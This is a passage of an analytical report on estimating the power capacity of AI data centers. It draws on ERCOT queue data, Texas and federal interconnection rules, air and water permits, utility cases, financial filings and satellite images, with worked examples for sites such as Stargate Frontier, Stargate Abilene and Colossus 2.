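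| Study and model | Completed an accepted study and sent the model | 205 GW |
| Agreement and deposit | Signed a contract with the utility and posted security | No public total |
| Construction | Ordered equipment and started building | No public total |
| Approval to energize | Received ERCOT's permission to switch on | 8.9 GW |
| Use | Drawn power from the grid | 4.0 GW |

The categories overlap. The 8.9 GW includes the 4.0 GW, and the 205 GW can include sites that are already running.

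The first three rows come from ERCOT's preliminary sorting of requests for Batch Zero, its first combined study of many large loads. A dynamic model is a computer model of how a site's equipment responds to grid disturbances, such as a sudden dip in voltage. These models matter because many data centers switch to backup power as soon as voltage dips, and suddenly losing a very large load can destabilize the grid. A developer would struggle to prepare a realistic model before choosing the main electrical equipment, so having one suggests that engineers have worked on the project.

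These three rows total almost 500 GW across 688 projects. The 150 projects with the most advanced studies, which ERCOT calls base load, account for 65 GW of requested load, or about 0.43 GW each. The 315 projects without an accepted study average 0.87 GW, twice as much. Large requests are therefore over-represented at the least advanced stage, and a few of them can add more to the total than dozens of smaller projects that are nearly ready.

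ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2026) instead sorts the queue into five categories: no studies submitted, under ERCOT review, planning studies approved, approved to energize but not operational, and observed energized. The definitions do not mention contracts, deposits or construction. ERCOT also moves megawatts into the first category if it reviewed a project's studies and did not approve the full amount, so an analyst who assumes that the whole category consists of new inquiries will misjudge some projects.

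For the two stages without a public total, an analyst has to look at each site. A signed service contract with minimum payments is much stronger evidence than a study, and orders for transformers and turbines are stronger still, because they cost a lot and take years to fill. McEntush cites a SemiAnalysis count of 75 GW of equipment orders for on-site power, which includes orders outside Texas but is less than a fifth of the data center requests in the Texas queue.

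The research firm BNEF estimated in August that a data center audit ordered by the Texas governor could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), about 12% of the data center requests. Its estimate is close to the results of the two rough calculations above, but BNEF was estimating delay and not the size of the queue, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

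### How past requests turned out

Most projects in the Texas (ERCOT) queue have not reached their start dates, so there is little history to judge them by. A chart reproduced by White & Case (2025) allows an early test, because it shows the June 2025 queue by requested start year. Customers wanted 18.2 GW by 2025 and 37.2 GW by 2026. By June 2026, half a year after 2025 ended, ERCOT had approved 8.9 GW and observed 4.0 GW in use, or 49% and 22% of what customers had wanted by 2025.

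The 22% figure is not a cancellation rate, because some of the missing load is late, some approved sites are still adding servers, and cryptocurrency mines, which are also in the queue, may cut their use when electricity is expensive. The 4.0 GW figure, however, overstates the customers' combined peak, because ERCOT adds up each customer's highest use during the month, and those peaks did not all occur at the same time.

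ERCOT's long-term forecast also looks high compared with recent growth. Peak demand in Texas rose from 85.5 GW in August 2023 to a little over 90 GW in 2026, about 5 GW in three years. Reaching the forecast 368 GW in 2032 would take about 46 GW of growth every year.

PJM, whose grid is larger than ERCOT's, expects data centers to add 30 GW to its region's demand between 2024 and 2030. Data center requests in Texas are 14 times as large, mainly because the Texas figure is the sum of everything customers asked for, while PJM's is a forecast of demand. PJM's forecast is not obviously cautious, since it exceeds the combined facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. An analyst comparing regions should use forecasts for both or, better, approved and measured loads for both.

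### What Texas now asks of applicants

Texas has started to make speculative requests more expensive. Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, directs the Public Utility Commission to set standards for new connections above 75 MW. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* lists the main requirements:

- proof of site control, meaning that the applicant owns or leases the land or has another legal interest in it
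- a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the first study
- a financial commitment, including security for each megawatt requested
- disclosure of backup generators and of any "substantially similar" request elsewhere in the state

McEntush reports that the final rules took effect on 8 October 2026, with a $100,000 study fee and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, so a 1 GW request needs a $50 million deposit. But a project that falls two years behind and loses its capacity forfeits only 20% of the deposit, or $10 million, plus whatever the utility has already spent. Pilz and colleagues project that a gigawatt of computing would cost $22 billion in 2030, and $10 million is about 0.05% of that. The deposit should discourage people who have no financing, but a large technology company could easily afford to hold places at several sites.

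Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, proposed a deposit for initial engineering of $1 million on loads up to 200 MW, plus $500,000 for each further 100 MW, according to comments that the power company NRG (2025) filed in Texas. Under that proposal, a 1 GW request would require a $5 million deposit, 50 times the Texas study fee.

How well site control indicates real demand also depends on what counts as control. NRG asked the commission to accept options as site control. An option gives a company the right to buy land later in exchange for a small payment now, so a developer could hold options on five sites for much less than it would cost to buy one.

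The disclosure rule is meant to expose duplicate requests. If one developer asks for 1 GW at each of five Texas sites, planners can see that it probably needs only one of them. But the rule covers only requests in Texas, so a company that also applies in Ohio and Virginia doesn't have to disclose those requests. The rule may also miss duplicate requests from separate developers competing for the same tenant.

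ERCOT's rules for Batch Zero go further. Vegas's presentation says ERCOT will check the claims of a sample of applicants and can disqualify those who cannot support them. It may ask for purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, land agreements and approvals, construction contracts, and agreements with the companies that will use the site. Requiring a signed agreement with a user would remove much of the double counting that a disclosure rule misses, since an AI company is unlikely to sign for the same capacity with five developers.

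According to its *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), ERCOT is the first US grid operator to study large customers in a batch and divide capacity among them. Each project in the batch will receive an allocation in megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. These allocations should be far more useful than the old queue total because they will reflect both what the customer wants and what the grid can deliver. ERCOT has not produced them yet because the governor's audit has put the study on hold.

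The first sorting left out 294 GW, or 59% of the requested power, but some of that demand may still be real. Most of the data centers in the queue can apply for later batches, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Developers of the excluded projects may just have missed the July deadline.

### The federal orders and the grid operators' replies

On 18 June 2026, the day the Texas commission approved the Batch Zero process, FERC issued its orders to six other grid operators. FERC wanted clearer procedures for applications and studies, and protection for other customers against paying for upgrades that only a data center needs. The orders also covered on-site generation, service for customers who can reduce their power use on request, and joint studies of large loads and the power plants beside them. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would solve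 these problems itself if the grid operators did not (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

The six operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them. These are the parts that bear most on speculative requests and on what outsiders can learn:

| Grid operator | Region | Proposal |
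|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest | A single 12-month study cycle for large loads and power plants; its transmission owners will probably handle cost recovery separately |
| MISO | Parts of the Midwest and South | Standard cost recovery agreements, security tied to the upgrades a project needs, and a public dashboard |
| SPP | Great Plains | A cap on the upgrade costs shared across the region, with the customer paying the rest |
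| NYISO | New York | Security agreements, cost allocation and public summaries of upgrades |
| ISO-NE | New England | Exit fee, credit support and upgrade costs charged to the customer |
| CAISO | California | Local utilities stay in charge, with a new interim option for flexible customers |

Holland & Knight expects developers to commit more cash and credit earlier, and to keep paying if they delay, shrink or abandon a project. For example, under SPP's formula, the region would share upgrade costs up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to any load above 50 MW, so a 1 GW site would get no more help than a 50 MW one. If the larger site's upgrades cost $200 million, the customer would pay $175 million over up to 40 years, with security backing the payments.

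A payment on that scale is better evidence of a developer's intentions than a $100,000 study fee, but it comes only after engineers have worked out which upgrades a project needs. Higher exit costs should therefore do more to remove speculative projects from the later stages of a queue than to deter initial inquiries.

NYISO's proposal would also make it harder to hide a large site by splitting it into several requests of, say, 49 MW. Its definition of a large load covers customers of 50 MW or more, and it counts demand at places within two miles and two electrical connection points of each other as one load.

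None of these rules is final. PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect on 16 March 2027 and also proposes a registry of existing large loads. State requirements will still differ even if FERC accepts all six filings.

### What public lists leave out

ERCOT publishes the total size of its large-load queue but not a list of the customers in it. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* points out that requests to use power lack the standard transparency rules that apply to requests to supply it. Outsiders can follow a proposed solar farm through the queue more easily than a proposed data center.

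The governor's audit could have changed this, but ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish only a combined report. The audit covers 465 projects and asks more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects had responded by early December. ERCOT then asked the developers for permission to release their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT offered to publish each site's county instead of its exact location, but participation remains voluntary, and the state will not name the projects that decline.

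The audit's combined results, due on 10 December, may give a better estimate of how much of the queue is real, but they will not help an analyst find a particular AI cluster. Companies that volunteer are also unlikely to be typical, since a developer with a secret customer has the most reason to refuse.

Local records also have gaps. McEntush describes commissioners in Hood County, Texas, who had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it. Code names are common because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a famous company is buying.

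## What do permits and utility filings reveal about a site?

Unlike a queue total, a permit covers a single site, and it usually lists an address, a company name and equipment. That is often enough to estimate the site's size even if the owner has not described it. But no agency collects these documents to measure computing, and each kind leads to different errors in the estimate.

### Air permits

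An air permit application includes an equipment list because the state uses the number, models and ratings of the engines to calculate emissions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that applications often contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

At a site that takes its power from the grid, most of the equipment listed in permits is diesel backup generators. Operators have traditionally bought enough of them to run the whole site, so the total backup capacity of a conventional site is a rough upper limit on its facility power. *Co-Located Load & Generation in ERCOT* (Moorty, 2025) gives the example of a 400 MW data center with 500 MW of backup.

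Permitted backup capacity can be a loose upper limit on a site's IT power. Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) describe two San Antonio campuses in a notice that they intend to sue the developer, Vantage Data Centers, and its power supplier, VoltaGrid, under the Clean Air Act. Their legal claims are allegations, but much of the evidence comes from the state's permit files. The first permits, effective in February 2024, covered 22 diesel generators at one campus and 33 at the other. Citing emails between a consultant and the state's reviewers, the groups put the original plans at about 32 and 48 MW of IT power. The generators now average 3 MW each. If the first ones were the same size, backup capacity was about twice the planned IT power at both campuses.

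Permits also go out of date. By July 2025, Vantage had revised its permits to cover 86 and 65 generators, so an analyst who had relied on the first versions would have missed almost two-thirds of the generators.

Developers can get some air permits quickly and with little publicity. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) describes a tiered system in Texas. The lowest tier, "permits by rule", can cover more than 150 MW of emergency diesel generators with no individual public notice or hearing. Gas plants whose emissions count as minor can register under a "standard permit" within weeks. Only major sources go through a full review. Baddour's *Country's Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers* reports that Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December for a permit for 206 generators with a total capacity of 519 MW and had it by 14 January.

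Companies sometimes install equipment before they have a permit. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, a newsletter article from the data company Cleanview, that SpaceX began installing gas turbines at a campus near Brownsville, Texas, before it had permission. The permit allows 35 temporary turbines with about 750 MW of capacity and eight permanent ones that would eventually replace them, so adding the two groups would overstate the plant's capacity.

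### Stargate Frontier: from a permit to a capacity estimate

Stargate Frontier is a campus that Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. VoltaGrid's first permit there covered 210 gas engines with 709 MW of capacity. On 19 November 2026, VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, which replaces the first one (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Adding the two permits would give 3,291 MW, which overstates the permitted capacity by 27%.

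The public record starts with the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's (TCEQ) *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit*, which shows that VoltaGrid applied on 12 December 2025. The notice gives a street address, map coordinates and a contact at VoltaGrid, and directs readers to the Abilene Public Library for a copy of the application, but it doesn't mention Vantage or OpenAI. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* calls the plant "ABI-1" and its customer "a nearby data center". The summary lists two models of gas engine and the proposed emissions, but not the number of engines or their total capacity.

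Even so, the emissions give a good idea of the plant's size. The summary lists 10.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. GW Ranch, another Texas project, has a permit for 7.65 GW and up to 33 million tons a year, or about 4,300 tons per megawatt. At that rate, VoltaGrid's plant would be about 2,460 MW, within 5% of the permitted figure. The estimate is close because both plants burn gas with similar efficiency and both applications seem to assume nearly constant operation.

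Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* gives the full equipment list from the permit file:

250 × 3.22 MW + 370 × 4.80 MW ≈ 2,581 MW

This is the engines' combined capacity, which is more than the site can safely use. Engines break down and need maintenance, and Cleanview reports no public plans for a grid connection, so the plant needs spares. Two other VoltaGrid projects suggest how many. Frontier's first permit covered 210 engines, of which 13 were for backup, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*. That leaves 94% for normal use. A VoltaGrid plant in Quincy, Washington, has 14 engines of the smaller model used at Frontier. They could generate 45 MW at Frontier's rating, but Washington State Department of Ecology's *Approval Order* gives the plant's maximum output as 30 MW, or 67% of that. This share may be low for Frontier, because the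 Quincy plant accepted limits to stay below the threshold for a major source.

| Share of capacity in use | Facility power | IT power at peak PUE 1.4 | IT power at peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no spares | 2.58 GW | 1.84 GW | 2.15 GW |
| 94%, as in Frontier's first permit | 2.42 GW | 1.73 GW | 2.02 GW |
| 67%, as in Quincy | 1.72 GW | 1.23 GW | 1.43 GW |

Allowing for spares, the permit suggests between 1.2 and 2.0 GW of IT power. The published plan is for 1.4 GW in ten buildings. An analyst who forgot the spares would overestimate the site's IT power by 32% to 54%.

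The permit has no information about chips. Based on the values in the earlier table, 1.4 GW of IT power would support about 1.7 million H100e with B200s or 5 million with Rubin chips. Cleanview expects most of the buildings to open in 2027, so Rubin chips are plausible for much of the campus.

### Why first permits can be far too small

Frontier's first permit covered enough power for three or four of the ten buildings, but Vantage was building all ten at once. The Texas Tribune describes a "small first, big later" strategy, in which data centers obtain minor permits and then apply for much larger ones. Bruce Buckheit, a former air enforcement chief at the Environmental Protection Agency, told reporters that the expansion of the Stargate site in Abilene should have been part of a single permit.

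Legal thresholds may explain the size of the first permits. In areas with clean air, a plant needs a full federal review if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Frontier's larger plant would emit 918 tons of carbon monoxide, or about 0.36 tons per megawatt. At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at roughly 700 MW, and the first permit was for 709 MW. San Antonio has a serious ozone problem, so the threshold there is 50 tons of nitrogen oxides, which Frontier's engines would reach at about 230 MW. VoltaGrid's two San Antonio plants average 211 MW.

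These matches don't prove intent, since emissions also depend on pollution controls and running hours. But a first permit just below a threshold is only weak evidence that the site will stay that size.

Splitting a site across several permits also hides its size. Vantage and VoltaGrid treated each San Antonio data center and each power plant beside it as a separate source, which produced four minor permits. Sierra Club and Public Citizen argue that each campus is a single source and needed a major permit. Either way, an analyst has to find all four permits to count the 423 MW of gas and 454 MW of diesel generation.

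A site's existing permit can understate its planned capacity, while a pending application can overstate it. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas with an on-site plant that *The Wall Street Journal* said could generate 1.6 GW. Thomas reports that its only permit covers 490 MW, less than a third of that figure, while its pending application is for up to 5.2 GW, more than three times the *Journal*'s figure.

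### Why backup generators understate the largest sites

Frontier's only diesel engines are 20 units of 2,012 horsepower each, about 30 MW in total, which restart the gas engines after a blackout. Spare gas engines provide the backup power that diesel generators provide elsewhere, so an analyst who assumed that diesel backup matched peak demand would mistake one of the largest AI campuses in the country for a 30 MW site.

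Epoch AI finds that backup capacity usually matches peak power but is sometimes much lower, and that this gap is becoming more common at the largest AI data centers. Cost and pollution limits on diesel generators are probably both reasons. The type of work also matters, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut, while a hospital's records system or a bank's payments need continuous power. The owner of an AI data center may therefore choose to protect the storage, network and cooling but not every AI chip.

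The San Antonio campuses have more diesel than gas capacity, so on-site power doesn't always replace conventional backup. A large number of backup generators is still evidence of a large site, but a site with few of them can no longer be assumed to be small.

### Utility-commission cases

A regulated utility that wants to build a power plant, or to serve a large customer on special terms, usually needs approval from the state utility commission. The commission opens a docket, a case file that holds the application, written testimony, questions from opponents and the final order. To justify a plant, the utility must explain how much new demand it expects, when it will arrive and who will pay if the customer leaves. Opponents can challenge these claims, so a docket is better evidence than an unexamined connection request. A docket can also open years before the site needs all its power.

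In late 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.26 GW, mainly because of Meta's Hyperion data center. The commission agreed in August 2025. If the plants matched the site's facility power exactly, its IT power would be 1.6 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1.9 GW at 1.2. Epoch AI's forecast for the complete site was 1.632 GW.

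The agreement is partly luck, because the plants feed Entergy's grid, which also serves other customers, and utilities need reserves for when a plant fails. For a site of the same size, a utility with spare capacity might need only one new plant, while one with old plants to replace might use the data center to justify three. Contract prices and the schedule for adding load are often confidential, and usually only parties to the case who sign a nondisclosure agreement can read them.

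Texas has fewer such cases. In most of the ERCOT region, generators compete in a market and their owners don't need the commission's approval to build. Senate Bill 6 now requires the commission to review some arrangements in which a new large load shares a site with a generator. According to Moorty's *Co-Located Electricity Generation, Data Centers, and Opportunities for Flexibility*, the review applies only to generators that were registered with ERCOT and existed on 1 September 2025. Frontier's engines are new, so the review doesn't cover the campus.

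### Building, water and tax records

Building permits give the number of buildings and their floor area, generally shortly before construction. Frontier's ten buildings will have 3.7 million square feet for 1.4 GW of IT power, or about 380 watts per square foot. An analyst could apply that ratio to another campus of the same design, but it would greatly overstate the power of an older cloud data center. Construction can also stop after the permits are in place. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

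Water and cooling permits can be more precise. A permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the capacity of its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute removes about 4.4 kW of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The cooling system removes heat from the servers and from some of the electrical equipment, so this figure lies between IT power and facility power. The method doesn't work for sites that use air-cooled chillers, such as Abilene.

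Tax records often appear early, because a company wants to know its taxes before it commits to a county. In a tax abatement agreement, a local government gives up part of its property tax, usually in return for a minimum investment by a certain date. Epoch AI has used one of these agreements as a source on the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

Power capacity is harder to estimate from a dollar figure than from a figure in gallons. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works, and $26 billion for servers and networks. A $6 billion investment agreement could therefore mean 500 MW if it covers only the buildings, or about 160 MW if it includes the servers.

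### What companies tell investors and lenders

Loan terms can also indicate a site's size. Thomas cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Morgan Stanley led a $15 billion loan for the Nexus campus after Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments. At $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $15 billion would pay for buildings to house 1.25 GW. A 1.6 GW power plant would support 1.1 to 1.3 GW of IT power at the usual peak PUE values, without allowing for spare capacity. The loan probably doesn't cover the chips but may cover part of the power plant.

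Developers have reason to publicize permits, which help attract tenants and funding. Fermi America (2026), a listed company, announced the final air permit for 6 GW of gas generation at its campus near Amarillo while it was still negotiating with tenants. It had contracts for just over 2 GW of generating equipment, which are better evidence than the permit of what it could build in the next few years.

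Suppliers' announcements provide another check. INNIO, which makes the engines for Frontier, confirmed an order of 92 units of 25 MW each, or 2.3 GW, for Oracle's AI data centers across Texas. Even if all of them went to Frontier, they would provide only 89% of the capacity in its permit, so VoltaGrid will either order more or install less than the permit allows.

Company figures also tend to exceed what a site uses. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, a group that includes two ERCOT employees, studied 54 data centers on the ERCOT system for a forecast. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, their paper, reports that maximum demand seldom reaches the level the grid connection allows or the capacity given in the press and on company websites.

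### How on-site gas moves the evidence

By 20 November 2026, Texas data centers had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas generation, by Cleanview's count. The state had just started issuing permits again after a two-month freeze. Only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. Air permits therefore overstate what is being built, as the interconnection queue does, though less severely, because a permit gives a developer the right to build but no obligation to.

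A campus with its own power plant and no grid connection may never appear in the interconnection queue. The air permit is then the main official record of its power, and an analyst who follows only the queue would miss sites as large as Frontier. But many on-site plants are temporary, and the demand they serve can appear in both the air permits and the queue. For example, ERock applied to install 3,428 small engines totaling 1,543 MW south of Midland for an unnamed "third party" that needs power until it can connect to the grid, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026).

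A reader commenting on the Cleanview newsletter claims that on-site gas generation can disappear from official view entirely, because campuses that use it can register as private-use networks, which keeps both their generation and their load out of ERCOT's planning forecasts.

A private-use network is a site that has its own generators and load behind one connection to the grid. ERCOT meters the site at that connection and counts only the net amount as load. A data center that uses 500 MW and generates 450 MW therefore appears in the load data as 50 MW.

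But ERCOT still collects information about registered sites. According to Moorty's slides, a new load beside a generator enters ERCOT's large-load process at 20 MW, compared with 75 MW for a load on its own. The owners must also report each year how much spare generation they expect to have. The form for this, ERCOT's *Declaration of Private Use Network Net Generation Capacity Availability* (2022), covers future years and any load expansions behind changes in spare generation. In *PUN output capacity changes* (2025), ERCOT reminded owners that the declarations were due by 1 February 2026.

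The larger gap in ERCOT's long-term forecast is campuses that never connect to the grid. Moorty defines a private-use network as a site whose generators are designed to run in step with the transmission grid, so a fully off-grid campus isn't one. ERCOT (2026) relies on utilities for the large-customer part of the forecast, so a campus that never asks a utility for service has no obvious way to be counted. The comment is probably right that some campuses are missing, but registration as a private-use network isn't the reason.

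The omission matters little for grid planning as long as those campuses stay off the grid, but it matters more to anyone using the forecast to measure AI growth. ERCOT has other ways to find these sites. For their separate forecast, Rosenberg and colleagues started from a commercial database of data centers and checked a sample against permit databases, satellite images and interviews with developers.

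### Secrecy, and how outsiders identify owners

The Texas Tribune reports that many developers require local governments and residents to sign non-disclosure agreements. Companies also use code names and subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and sometimes another company holds the permit. But Microsoft applied under its own name for a federal operating permit for its San Antonio campus.

The names on permits can also change. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the "Longhorn Data Center" in Taylor County lists the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the holder. The permit's coordinates suggest that this is the Stargate campus in Abilene. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a letter from the site's environmental consultant, shows that the association took over in June 2025, so a search for the previous owner's name could miss the current permit.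 TCEQ numbers sites and companies separately, so researchers can follow a site through a change of owner and look for a company's other sites.

Sierra Club and Public Citizen traced the San Antonio campuses through public records. The county's property register listed the owners of the two parcels as Vantage Data Centers TX1 and TX2. State company filings showed that these companies had changed their names to TX11 and TX21. The state's list of data centers registered for tax purposes then led to the operator, a third Vantage company. Anyone could repeat these steps, but they would have been harder if the subsidiaries had not carried the parent company's name.

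Frontier was easier to identify because companies had announced the project. An Oracle fact sheet described an on-site gas plant with Jenbacher engines, and the TCEQ summary lists engines of the same make, in the same county, from the supplier Vantage had named as its partner. GW Ranch took longer to identify because Texas issued its permit to the developer, Pacifico Energy, in January 2026, and Cleanview reported only later that Amazon was behind the project.

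Companies can redact less from air permits than from utility dockets. A company can ask the state to keep trade secrets out of the public file, but the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emissions data secret. Even if a company concealed the number and type of its engines, readers could still roughly estimate the plant's capacity from its annual tonnage of emissions.

The tenant is often harder to identify than the owner. Property and company registers show who owns the land, but a lease between a developer and an AI company is usually private. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even when its analysis of the site is otherwise complete.

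## What do satellite and thermal images add?

Satellite images can show whether a company has built what its permits allow, and analysts can buy them even for countries that publish no permits. Most resemble ordinary photographs, but thermal images record heat, so they can also show which machines were running when the camera passed overhead.

### Recognizing a data center from above

From above, a data center is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI looks for three features that together set a data center apart:

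- cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are rectangular units in a row along the building
- a substation, which in the US usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it

A building the size of a data center with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study's author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources share some methods.

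These features vary between sites. Chinese substations are often inside a building with cables coming out, and some in the United Arab Emirates are indoors because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was completed. An analyst needs about 30 centimeters per pixel or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts therefore tend to follow construction with free images and pay for a sharper one when they need to count equipment.

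Analysts also need to know roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana. According to the federation's study, an analyst probably could not reliably find a data center from images alone.

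### From fans to megawatts

The cooling system has to keep up with the heat from the servers, so its size indicates the IT load. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model. It estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. A formula then gives the site's IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

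The cooling overhead is a correction for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives these towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. The water flow in the site's permit converts to 212 MW (see the previous section), which is less than 1% higher.

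That is a good test of how well the model measures cooling equipment, but it is weaker evidence about the servers, because an owner can install more cooling than the servers need. Small measurement errors also matter. At 30 centimeters per pixel, a 5.5-meter fan is about 18 pixels wide. If cooling capacity is proportional to the fan's area, measuring the fan one pixel too wide raises the estimate by about 11%.

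### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model's results with a different kind of reference, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The results were 77% to 118% of the reference value.

Errors at new sites could be larger, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data used to measure its errors. The biggest errors were higher before that tuning. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. More broadly, Epoch AI claims that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, which means one in five would have a larger error.

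At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, an image-based estimate can be compared with the company's own figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 air-cooled chillers in a September 2025 image and estimated that they could support 200 MW. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 in August and also estimated about 200 MW. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares, later described the first cluster there as 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the AI servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power.

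| Site and date | From cooling equipment | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling | 212 MW, from a permit | 99% |
| Colossus 2, September–October 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW of IT power, from the S-1 | 84% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 850 MW | 946 MW of IT power, from the S-1 | 90% |

If SpaceX meant all IT power, the last two ratios would be 95% and 102%. SpaceXAI may also have added chillers between the September image and the cluster's start in October. The June 2026 comparison is a weaker test than the first two because Epoch AI already had the filing when it made its estimate.

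Mistaking one kind of cooling for another leads to much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook rows of large fans for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. They were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat because air cools less efficiently than evaporating water. Epoch AI noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, so a smaller error of the same kind would have been easier to miss.

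Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Amazon's New Carlisle site, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, probably uses this design, so the estimate for it must depend mostly on other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

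### Stargate Abilene, building by building

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Some are direct reports, and others come from its cooling and chip models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. For all eight buildings, that makes about 1,180 MW, compared with 1,520 MW at the top of the range.

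On 10 September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts". That is an average of 103 MW per building. An analyst who assumed 147 MW per building would conclude from the same total that about four were ready.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 103 MW matches the IT power per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier, while 147 MW is facility power. Their ratio is 1.43, close to Epoch AI's default peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.4. The chip count is also consistent with 103 MW, since each building holds about 50,000 GB200 GPUs, which would need about 105 MW of IT power at 2.09 kW each.

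The dates are harder to establish than the power. The table shows when Epoch AI believes each building started operating, and why.

| Buildings | Start | Total IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW | Image with neatly parked cars and no construction equipment; Crusoe's announcement |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with a January image |
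| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 412 MW | Looked finished in March, but Oracle's post of 22 April implied they were not yet running |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 824 MW | Comparison with the progress of building 3 |

Epoch AI initially counted building 2 as probably operational in September 2025. It later moved the date to December, which halved the estimate of the site's working capacity in September.

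The November 2026 figure is also uncertain. In March 2026, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had in September 2025, about seven months before building 3 is thought to have started. Epoch AI therefore assumed that building 8 would be ready by early November. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the 824 MW depends on this comparison.

Substation capacity provides another check on the estimates. Epoch AI considered the site's first substation, rated at 200 MW, large enough for buildings 1 and 2. But the two buildings could draw 294 MW at peak (147 MW each), so they may also have needed the gas turbines beside them. Crusoe had a permit for a 360 MW plant there, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

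### Ajman: images against a press release

Khazna, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with free satellite images of the site. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the site's outline and disturbed ground, so Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground, was accurate.

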